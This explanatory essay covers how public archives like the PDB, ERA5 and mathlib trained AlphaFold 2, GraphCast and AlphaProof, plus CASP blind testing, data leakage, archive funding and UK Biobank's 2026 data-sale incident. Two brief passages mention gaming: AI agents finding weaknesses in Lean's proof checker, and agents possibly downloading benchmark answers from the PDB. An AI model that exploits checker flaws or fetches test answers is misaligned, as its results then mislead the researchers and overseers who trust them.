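In a 2020 blind test of protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about a third of the next best program's. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 on public archives that biologists built for their own research. AI systems for forecasting the weather and for proving theorems have also learned from shared collections, but they relied on different properties of the data.

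### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, and it learned to do this from measured structures in the PDB. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, used structures released by 30 April 2018. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, put the number of structures used at about 132,000. Because the PDB holds many near-copies of popular proteins, the developers grouped similar sequences and sampled each member of a large group less often.

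The PDB's record-keeping also helped. Every entry has a release date, so Jumper and colleagues could test the model on structures that came out after the training cut-off. On 3,144 protein chains with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, roughly the width of a carbon atom. Seven of Murthy's fabricated structures were still current entries on the cut-off date, but the developers downloaded their copy of the archive in August 2019, more than a year after the PDB removed the last of them. The developers therefore avoided these structures without having to know about the case, though seven bad structures among 132,000 would hardly have changed the model.

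AlphaFold 2 also needs the sequences of related proteins, which contain indirect evidence of shape. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often damages the protein unless the other changes to match. Positions that change together across many species are therefore likely to be close in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 searches sequence databases for relatives of the protein being predicted and aligns their sequences to find these patterns.

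The largest of these databases, BFD, contains about 2.2 billion sequences from UniProt and other collections, including proteins found in soil and the sea. When Jumper and colleagues left BFD out of the search, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 0.7 points without MGnify, another large collection of environmental sequences, and by 6.1 points without both, so each could largely make up for the loss of the other. Accuracy drops substantially when AlphaFold 2 finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, while more than about 100 adds little.

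The third source of training data was AlphaFold 2 itself. The developers used an early version to predict structures for 355,993 sequences and kept the predictions with high confidence scores. They then trained a new model from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB, which considerably improved accuracy. Because the PDB's policy was to keep predictions out, the developers knew which structures were measured and which were predicted, so they could filter the predictions and keep measured structures in the mix.

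Curated annotations also helped AlphaFold 2's developers interpret its predictions. The model often gave low confidence scores to long stretches of a protein, and the developers did not know why. In EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*, team leader John Jumper explains that UniProt's annotations linked low confidence to regions with no fixed shape. Jumper calls public data "essential" to AlphaFold and credits their careful curation for the model's ability to handle so many kinds of protein.

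### How many structures did it need?

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without its training code or its full training data, so other researchers rebuilt both. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes the replacement data, which Ahdritz and colleagues used to train their own version, OpenFold. They scored it on nearly 200 recent structures, using a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the predicted distances between atoms match the experimental ones. OpenFold averaged 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.913.

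Ahdritz and colleagues then retrained OpenFold on much less data. They picked protein chains at random in some runs and kept only certain fold types, which are groups of proteins with the same overall arrangement, in others.

| Structures used for training | Protein chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
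| 10% of fold types | About 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of fold types | About 2,000 | 0.57 |

The scores are lower than 0.91 because these were short training runs without the extra predicted structures. A model trained on 7.6% of the chains still did almost as well as one trained on all of them. Variety mattered more than quantity, since training on a thousand chains picked at random gave a better result than training on twice as many from a narrow range of folds.

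AlphaFold 2 therefore owes much of its success to its design. Trained on only 1,000 chains, OpenFold scored slightly above the 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues believe the first AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 chains, and they conclude that the new design is 100 times as data-efficient. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* gives the first AlphaFold's training set as 29,427 structures, which would make the ratio about 29. The two scores also come from different test proteins. The improvement is large either way, but it is probably less than 100-fold.

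Computing power seems to have been less of a limit. The main training of AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. OpenFold needed about 50,000 hours of processor time, but reached roughly 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. These figures leave out any computing DeepMind used on designs it rejected.

Ahdritz and colleagues' results do not show that the PDB could have stopped at 10,000 structures, because the team drew its random samples from an archive that already covered a wide range of proteins. The first 10,000 structures deposited would have been less varied. Every run could also use the full sequence databases, which contain a lot of structural information, and the team warns that the design might not work for problems without such evidence. The model also failed to learn rarer structural features in a short run on a small sample.

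The experiments also changed only the number and variety of structures, not their accuracy, so they can't show how much curation mattered. Jumper's opinion on that point remains a developer's judgement. A direct test would be to train the same model on structures with deliberate errors, such as shifted sequences or swapped ions, and measure how quickly its predictions got worse as errors were added.

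### Decades of weather on one grid

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the laws of physics to calculate what will happen next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next.

Raw weather observations are hard to use for training. Weather stations, balloons and satellites measure different things at different times, with large gaps between them, and the instruments have changed over the decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) addresses these problems with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a "reanalysis". For each 12-hour period, software combines the observations with an earlier forecast to produce a complete picture of the atmosphere. According to *GraphCast* (2022), ECMWF used the same 2016 version of its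 forecasting model throughout, so differences between 1985 and 2015 are much less likely to come from software changes.

GraphCast's developers used ERA5 data from 1979 to January 2022 for training and testing, at six-hour intervals on a quarter-degree grid. That is about 63,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, each covering more than a million locations. They relied mainly on the data's consistency. But unlike a PDB entry, an ERA5 record is partly calculated by a physical model, so a machine learning model trained on it can learn the physical model's errors as well as the weather.

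Forecasting centres now use such models every day. ECMWF's own system, AIFS, has been operational since 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). A second version produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and on its own operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. ECMWF reports that this version runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

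On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both AIFS and its physics-based system, which run side by side, and stopped running GraphCast and other outside models, which it had offered as experiments (ECMWF, 2026). GraphCast is still used in the United States, where in December 2025 the weather agency NOAA introduced a version fine-tuned on its own data, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. NOAA also has a set of AI forecasts that stays useful a day longer than its physics-based equivalent. Combining the two sets works better than using either alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

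The AI models still depend on the older system. AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis that ECMWF produces with its physical model, and when ECMWF changed that analysis for the May upgrade, the old AIFS got worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%. They fixed this by fine-tuning the model on data from the new analysis, though a small effect remained in the Arctic, probably because they had little winter data on sea ice. An archive that improves its data can therefore make a model trained on the earlier version less accurate, so its users need warning and sample data in advance.

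This dependence may not last. Meteorological Technology International's *machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes ERA5 as the basis for training most leading AI weather systems, but reports that ECMWF scientists are testing whether a model can reconstruct past weather directly from observations. If it can, they would still need the shared observations but not the traditional reanalysis.

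### A library in which software checks every proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its users have been building its library, mathlib, since 2017. By September 2026, mathlib contained more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). Mathematician Mitchell Taylor considers this body of checked work the main reason to use Lean (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026).

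A program called the kernel checks every step of every proof, so validation takes far less work than at the PDB or UniProt. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a new checker can go through all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. But checkers can have faults too, and de Moura describes how AI agents turned out to be very good at finding weaknesses in the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can test a proof with several programs. Even a perfect checker shows only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to decide whether the statement means what its author intended.

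AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned from mathlib how to write Lean and imitate experts. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first trained it on general mathematical text and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing the state of an unfinished proof with the step a human took next.

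Most of AlphaProof's later learning came from practice. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones, often writing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, Lean checked each attempt, and the training software used the results to improve AlphaProof. Even a bad translation could be useful, because it was still a valid problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

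Mathlib helped start AlphaProof's training but supplied only a small part of it. After fine-tuning on mathlib, AlphaProof trained with Lean's checker, and its results on unseen problems improved greatly during that stage. The checker may have mattered more than the stored proofs, since it could test millions of new attempts without a human.

In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof builds on mathlib and includes 106 files adapted from two other community projects. The agents used mathlib for the foundations but wrote most of the advanced number theory themselves. They wrote about 13 million lines of their own, including 29,511 theorems, which is more than five times the length of mathlib. Xena's *FLT* (2026), from a blog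 about mathematics in Lean, explains that the agents also followed a known human proof.

Other AI proofs depended on mathlib less, or at least less visibly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. The other nearly 400 give their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI's model may have learned from mathlib, but it did not need the library to state or check those results.

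OpenAI also put its 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, into Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. It multiplies the 166 pages by 40 hours per page, a rule of thumb for textbooks, and then by 20 because research papers are denser. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the estimate would be 6,640 hours.

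None of these cases measures how an AI system would have done without mathlib, but there is good reason to think it would have been slower. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) points out that systems that can't find an existing result in mathlib have to prove it again for each problem. AI systems have also started to fill the library's gaps. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues used language models to produce 1,506 checked proofs of small facts that mathematicians take for granted, and a few were accepted into mathlib.

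A proof that passes the checker may still not be accepted into mathlib. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat proof is not yet in a form mathlib would take. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but fear that rushing it could do lasting damage. A library full of correct but disorganised proofs would be harder for both people and AI systems to build on.

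### Why a large collection is not enough

AlphaFold, GraphCast and AlphaProof all succeeded, so studying them alone can't show how often a shared collection leads to success. A field with plenty of data but no comparable success is a useful test.

One such field is multiomics, in which researchers collect many kinds of molecular data on the same cells or patients, such as DNA sequences, gene activity and protein levels, to understand how a body works or predict who will become ill. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives it as an example of a field whose data are rich and large but have little predictive power. The paper also notes that there is no clear way to divide the data into units for a model, as developers do with text.

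Many scientific datasets are hard to learn from, partly because they have many measurements but few samples. Suppose researchers measure the activity of 20,000 genes in 200 patients, and none of the genes affects the disease. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 1,000 genes will seem linked to it anyway. A model can learn these accidental patterns and then fail on new patients. Molecular data may also omit age, diet, treatment and other things that affect a patient's health, whereas a protein's sequence usually contains most of what determines its shape.

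Channing and Ghosh list features that make a scientific problem suitable for AI, including systematically produced data, a clear measure of success, repeatable experiments and well-understood uncertainty. Structure prediction has most of these features, and Lean offers an unusually clear measure of success. Multiomics is an imperfect counterexample, because Channing and Ghosh also complain that much scientific data is scattered in incompatible formats. Better archives might help, but they would not supply the missing information about each patient.

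Other fields have data but no shared archive. Physicists use a technique called ARPES to study materials by measuring the electrons that light knocks out of them. According to *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2026), most results from four decades of ARPES have stayed in individual laboratories. Papers include only a small selection, usually the successful measurements, and often omit details such as the condition of the sample's surface, which can make two measurements of the same material look quite different. Shen and colleagues hope a shared database could eventually support a general AI model of such materials, which would be hard to attempt without such a database.

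The archives were built for purposes other than machine learning. Crystallographers set up the PDB to exchange structures about half a century before AlphaFold 2. GraphCast's developers used some observations that were over 40 years old. Mathlib contributed sooner, within about seven years of its creation.

Nobody deciding whether to fund the PDB in 1971 could have sensibly estimated its value to AI, and the same is probably true of many archives now. Funding only archives with a clear AI application would have excluded the PDB, and funding every archive in the hope of another AlphaFold would mean spending a lot on data that never led to one. It is safer to pay for archives that are already useful to their own field, and to keep their records complete enough for later uses. Shen and colleagues take this view of the database they want physicists to build, whose first purpose is to make today's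 research more reproducible.

### What the models inherited

According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. This can help, for example, when a protein usually appears in the archive with a metal ion, because the prediction then tends to leave the right space for the ion. But the PDB overrepresents proteins that form good crystals, since many entries come from X-ray crystallography. *Protein AI Series Part 8*, a researcher's blog post, reports that proteins embedded in cell membranes and proteins without a fixed shape are among the underrepresented groups, and that models are less accurate on such groups.

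The OpenFold experiments show how a biased sample can affect a model. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one version almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets. The helix-trained version predicted a helical protein well, but it failed to form the sheets in a protein made of them and added a small helix where none belonged. The sheet-trained version made the opposite mistake. Neither failed completely, which suggests that a model can partly overcome a gap in its training data.

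Proteins that switch between two very different shapes are a harder test. Bryant and Noé trained CFold, a model with AlphaFold 2's design, on a version of the PDB that left out the alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of these shapes correctly, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. Most of its successes involved small or moderate changes, and it consistently failed on proteins that refold into a substantially different structure. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold to investigate whether AlphaFold 2's earlier successes with such proteins came from memorising structures in its training data. A developer who tested only on shapes already in the archive could easily overestimate what the model had learned.

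The PDB also has too few examples of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. The small molecules in its entries may instead be ions or the cell's own helper molecules, and drug companies hold many relevant structures that they have not published. This gap matters for newer models such as AlphaFold 3, which was also trained on the public PDB and predicts how proteins bind other molecules. The shortage is more severe for RNA. Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the archive.

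Developers often fill such gaps with predicted structures, which can introduce new biases. *Protein AI Series Part 8* reports that OpenFold3, a later model, learned from 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 3 and 300,000 from the PDB, so about 98% of its examples were predictions. Any mistake that AlphaFold 3 makes regularly could appear thousands of times in the training data.

*AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) tested this problem in models that suggest a sequence to fit a given protein shape. Models trained on AlphaFold's predicted shapes did best when tested on such shapes, because they had learned the predictions' peculiarities. Models trained only on experimentally determined structures from the PDB also did well on this test.

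Gaps in mathlib similarly affected AlphaProof. The library lacked much of what Olympiad geometry needs, so Hubert and colleagues excluded geometry when they tested the system on past Olympiad problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, for geometry. Lean could guarantee that the proofs in mathlib were correct, but not that the library covered every area of mathematics equally well.

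## How did blind tests keep claims about models honest?

AlphaFold 2 became famous through a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The Decoder recounts that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public, so they can't have trained on the answers. Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* quotes Moult's view that without such clear tests the field would have spent years on methods that didn't work.

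### Borrowing structures before release

A laboratory knows a protein's sequence before it has solved the structure, and most depositors keep their PDB entries on hold until their paper appears. Until then, the structure has been solved or soon will be, but entrants can't look it up.

In its call for targets, CASP asks laboratories to lend such structures. The deadline for offering one to the latest round, CASP17, was 10 July 2026. Depositors with entries on hold could nominate them through the PDB's interface. Laboratories had to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the public PDB until the modelling ended, and give the organisers the coordinates by 1 September. In return, CASP invites those who lend structures to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

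The organisers publish the sequence, and research teams and automated servers submit predicted structures by a deadline. Many targets are complexes of several protein chains, and for these CASP (2026) describes two stages. Entrants first predict the structure without knowing how many copies of each chain the complex contains. They then learn the number and try again, which helps to show how much of their error came from miscounting.

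Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. They can't compete in the category they assess, and entrants may not contact them directly. Assessors may introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round, so that others can see what difference the change made. Entrants who don't submit a description of their method get no recognition from the assessors.

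The best-known measure is the global distance test, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted protein backbone over the measured one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position. The score is the average of the four percentages:

*score* = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) ÷ 4

If 60% of residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is the average of the four percentages, about 84. The wider limits give partial credit to a model that has the right overall shape but is wrong in detail.

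### What the tests confirmed and refuted

Chen reports that scores generally ranged from the 30s to the 50s before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 began to score in the 90s. According to The Decoder, its predictions were as accurate as experiments for 70 of the nearly 100 targets. DeepMind did not publish the code until the following year, but other scientists had good reason to believe the result because DeepMind could not have seen the answers.

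The 2024 round, CASP16, was less dramatic. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets.

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Almost no improvement since 2022, probably because predictions are close to the limits of experimental accuracy |
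| Protein complexes | Typical score of about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains, with room to improve |
| RNA | Poor results unless a related structure was already known |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 had a median error just over 1 ångström, but many larger failures |
| Molecules with several shapes | Partial success on five of ten targets, but high accuracy on only one |

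The RNA result contradicted claims that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind AlphaFold, had solved the structures of RNA and DNA. CASP16 and a later public contest showed that deep learning methods were usually no better than older ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of training data, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

The contest also tested predictions of how strongly a molecule binds its protein, which matters for choosing drug candidates. The predictions had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.42 with the measurements. If there are no ties, that means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not improve their predictions.

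Blind tests can also show that a model is better than its critics think. Some reports had said that models are less accurate on proteins embedded in cell membranes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between these and other proteins over the last three rounds, though they had only 15 membrane examples. Size seemed to matter more. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins for which even the best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from targets with at least 500 residues.

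AlphaFold's confidence scores did well too. CASP16 gave entrants about 8,000 models for each of many proteins and asked them to pick the most accurate. The model that AlphaFold 2's own scores ranked first was typically 0.02 worse than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods picked models that were about 0.05 worse. A program's confidence scores for its own output can therefore be useful evidence, at least after an outside test has shown that they are reliable.

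The CASP17 organisers concentrated on tasks that deep learning had not mastered, such as predicting how antibodies bind their targets. By early June, CASP (2026) had registered 269 groups and released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets. The prediction season closed on 11 September, and the conference in Rome was due to open on 30 November.

*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several CASP categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. The news came from the supercomputer centre, which has an interest in the result, but others can check the claim because CASP publishes every group's predictions and scores.

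### How leakage inflates a score

Suppose a test has 100 items, and 40 of them closely resemble examples in the training data. A model gets 95% of the familiar items right and 60% of the others. Its reported score is

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 38% + 36% = 74%.

Someone who uses the model on new material should expect it to get 60% right. Leakage can also put the wrong model first. A second model that gets 80% of the familiar items and 68% of the new ones right scores 72.8% overall. It ranks below the first model, although it is eight points better on new material, which is what most users care about.

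CASP's secrecy keeps the exact answers out of the training data, but a target can still resemble a structure that is already public. This was a problem with the drug-like molecules in CASP16. Two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, provided four sets of results containing 228 complexes, 189 of them for a single protein. All four proteins were well-known drug targets, and the PDB already held structures of them bound to other molecules, as well as fragments similar to many of the test molecules.

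Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that these similarities probably helped the models. They cite a separate benchmark in which such methods were dramatically less accurate on new kinds of complex. AlphaFold 3's median error of about 1 ångström is therefore relevant to a chemist refining a known type of drug, but it is weak evidence of how the program would do with a new type. CASP16 had only one target that called for new classes of molecule. One group predicted it accurately, which is encouraging, but one target is too few to measure a success rate.

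Assessors had the same difficulty with proteins that take several shapes, when the PDB already held a similar one.

Developers can reduce the problem by reporting results on familiar and unfamiliar items separately. They can also remove everything similar to the test items from the training data and train the model again, as Bryant and Noé did when they withheld alternative protein shapes from CFold. This gives a clearer answer, but outsiders can do it only if they know what the model was trained on and can afford to repeat the training. They also have to set a limit on how similar the training data can be to the test items. A loose limit leaves some leakage, and a very strict one may remove examples that users would want the model to learn from.

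AI agents that can search for information create another way for answers to leak into a test. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could use sequence and structure databases, but much worse without them. This does not show that they copied answers, since related sequences are legitimate evidence that AlphaFold 2 also uses. But an agent with access to the PDB may be able to download the answers to a test unless the test uses structures that have not been released.

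### Who pays for the test?

For years CASP depended on funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2024 financial year. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or about $13,000 for each of CASP16's targets. This is much less than the cost of determining a structure, because laboratories share results that other grants have already paid for.

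The grant period ended on 31 May 2025, and NIH did not renew the funding. CASP nearly shut down before Google DeepMind provided interim money that summer. The footer on each page of the 2026 website still lists an NIH institute as CASP's sponsor, but that line predates the end of the grant, so it is poor evidence of who funds CASP now.

DeepMind's support rescued a public test but also created a conflict of interest. The company did not enter in 2022, but it has a stake in the results because most of the methods in CASP16 used some version of AlphaFold and the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison. A funder could press for categories that suit its products, or withdraw after an embarrassing result. Organisers who fear losing the money might also avoid such a result without being asked.

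CASP's rules make it hard for a funder to influence the scoring, because the assessors don't compete in what they assess and anyone can recalculate scores from the published predictions if the experimental data are also public. The rules do less to protect earlier decisions about what to test. CASP's scientific advisory board includes people who build prediction programs, such as David Baker of the University of Washington and John Jumper, whom the website lists under Google DeepMind. Their expertise is valuable, but they should probably not help choose categories or measures that could favour their own programs.

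There is no obvious sign that DeepMind's money has made CASP's judgements more lenient. The organisers' overview of CASP16, submitted in October 2025, bluntly describes deep learning's failures on RNA. For CASP17, they told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably too easy to be a target. But CASP16 took place before DeepMind paid anything, so CASP17 will be better evidence.

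Relying on DeepMind would be risky even without a conflict of interest. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved the dedicated team and that Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic. Moult was not surprised, since DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear measure of success and largely solved it. A company that has moved on to other problems has less reason to pay for the test. An endowment would avoid this risk, as it would for the PDB. At the same 4% spending rate, it would need about $16 million to replace the NIH grant.

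### Keeping a test set valid

CASP uses each target only once, because the structure usually enters the PDB after the round and developers can then train on it. Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets for the first sixteen rounds, an average of about 81 per round. Suitable targets are getting harder to find now that the organisers want only difficult structures. This also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a model could improve and still score lower on a more difficult set.

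Other blind tests get their unseen answers in different ways. CAMEO tests prediction servers each week, in the short period between the PDB's announcement of new sequences and its release of their structures. In CAFA, a contest for predicting what proteins do, entrants submit predictions and the organisers wait for experimental results to accumulate in public databases. Cheating is very difficult because nobody knows the answers at the deadline, but the organisers can't control which proteins researchers study.

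Where no such supply exists, someone has to pay for new experiments. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did so for its Virtual Cell Challenge, in which entrants predict how human cells respond when researchers suppress a gene. According to Chen, it gave entrants results for 150 genes to train on, used another 50 for a public leaderboard, and kept a further 100 secret for the final ranking. The secret set is needed because entrants who keep adjusting a model to climb the leaderboard may end up fitting it to those 50 genes in particular, even if they never see the answers.

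All these tests need an organiser who decides when to release the answers and can obtain new ones. The organiser also shouldn't compete, because it could use the answers, and rivals would doubt even an honest win.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Laboratories that provide a structure may have to delay their papers, and other scientists wait longer for the data. Outsiders can't examine the test while it is running, so they can't point out a badly chosen target or a wrong answer. Experimental structures do contain errors. In CASP16, comparison with the predictions led an assessor to suggest possible improvements to three of them. If a test's answer is wrong, an accurate model loses points, and people who see only the scores can't tell why.

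CASP limits these drawbacks by keeping most answers secret for only a few months. But its 2026 call for targets lets laboratories keep their data confidential after the assessment, which may persuade drug companies to take part. For those targets, outsiders have to trust the assessors. An organiser who kept every answer secret permanently could use the same test for years and would need far fewer new experiments, but nobody outside could check any of the results.

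## Who may use the data, and what do they owe in return?

CASP's secrecy is mostly temporary, but some archives never open their data to everyone. They may require users to register, get a committee's approval, or do all their work on the archive's own computers.

### Four kinds of access

| Archive | What a user must do | What the rule protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Nothing | Everyone's freedom to copy and reuse the data | Depositors lose control once an entry is public |
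| GISAID (virus sequences) | Register and accept conditions | Credit for the laboratories that supply sequences | Researchers can't republish the sequences they used |
| dbGaP (human genetic data) | Get a committee's approval for each request | The privacy of the people studied | Paperwork and waiting |
| UK Biobank (health data) | Get a project approved and work on a secure platform | The privacy of the people studied | Researchers depend on the platform's tools and can't work when it closes |

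The PDB has no access agreement for users to break. But it also doesn't ask who they are, so it can't contact the people who downloaded an entry that later proved false.

GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and not share the sequences with anyone who has not registered. These terms reassure laboratories that fear others will use their data to publish first, but readers who want to check a published analysis also need accounts. Critics have complained that GISAID's managers can suspend a researcher without a clear explanation, and that outsiders know too little about who makes such decisions. Whoever controls registration has a lot of power over a field, so such an archive needs published grounds for suspension and an independent appeals process.

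NIH runs dbGaP, whose committee reviews every request, even a second one from the same person. By law, only federal employees can decide who gets access. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), researchers disliked being left out of these decisions. Requests came from all over the world, and it was unclear whether the scientists who had supplied data on US residents wanted that data to go abroad. The US government partly settled this question in 2025 with rules that prohibit knowingly sharing Americans' health data with people or institutions in certain "countries of concern".

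dbGaP did not provide a place to analyse its data, so approved users had to work on them elsewhere. From then on, the archive relied mainly on the agreement they had signed. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, doubt that such agreements are enforceable. Repositories often lack the staff and legal powers to check what users do, and suspending an offender for a while is unlikely to deter misuse.

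All of Us, another NIH programme, approves researchers instead of individual requests. A researcher's institution must sign a contract accepting responsibility for its users, and 1,038 had done so by December 2024. The researcher takes a course, passes an exam, accepts a code of conduct and publishes a description of each new study. More sensitive data, such as whole genomes, are in a separate tier. Researchers can analyse individual records on the programme's platform but can't download them. Approving researchers saves them from applying repeatedly, but the approach depends heavily on the platform's controls.

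### How UK Biobank's data came to be offered for sale

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records with names, addresses and other direct identifiers removed. In 2021 it opened a secure platform for analyzing the data, and in 2024 it required nearly all new projects to use the platform. Researchers could export their results but not the participants' records.

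On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) reports that its staff examined more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer individual records, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000 participants.

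In two of the three cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify this. The third case was still partly unexplained in June. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but did not check files that researchers had created. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered participants' data and exported it as if it were results.

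UK Biobank had followed the Five Safes, a common framework under which an archive considers the safety of its data, projects, people, settings and outputs. It vetted registered researchers, but that did not stop their colleagues from using their passwords. It checked outputs by reviewing publications, which would not catch someone who sold data without publishing anything.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, which ended every analysis in progress. It notified 28,582 researchers, some of whom said they would miss thesis deadlines or conference submissions. It first expected to reopen in early May, but in a later notice, *UKB-RAP*, it planned a phased return from September, with no downloads at first and a six-month extension for every project. Cui (2026) writes in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the platform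 had passed an outside security check by 22 October but was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester has invited users to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

The harm to participants seems to have been small. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and it knows of no case in which anyone identified a participant without that person's help. By 22 May, 158 people, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact, had confirmed that they were withdrawing. However, all five members of the investigating committee already sat on other UK Biobank committees. The independent expert who advised them pointed out that, without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the listings. It could also have missed earlier ones.

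Closing the platform did not remove copies that had already been downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies after their agreements ended. Researchers had also accidentally posted participants' data when sharing their computer code. UK Biobank had publicly responded to that problem only a month before the listings appeared.

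The main remedy is to check every file before it leaves the platform. UK Biobank estimated that doing this by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, over four times the number of biocurators the PDB had in 2016. It therefore plans to start with a small manual service and add an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank states in its report that a repeat "should no longer be possible" once the checks are in place. That is too confident, because a checker may miss disguised data and can't affect the copies that institutions already hold.

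Inoue (2026) concludes in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that archives in general need to keep overseeing users after approving them. In July, the UK Department of Health and Social Care published new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that the guidance focuses on the Five Safes, the framework UK Biobank was already using. The framework lists the right things to check, but an archive still needs a working control for each one.

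### Why human data need different rules

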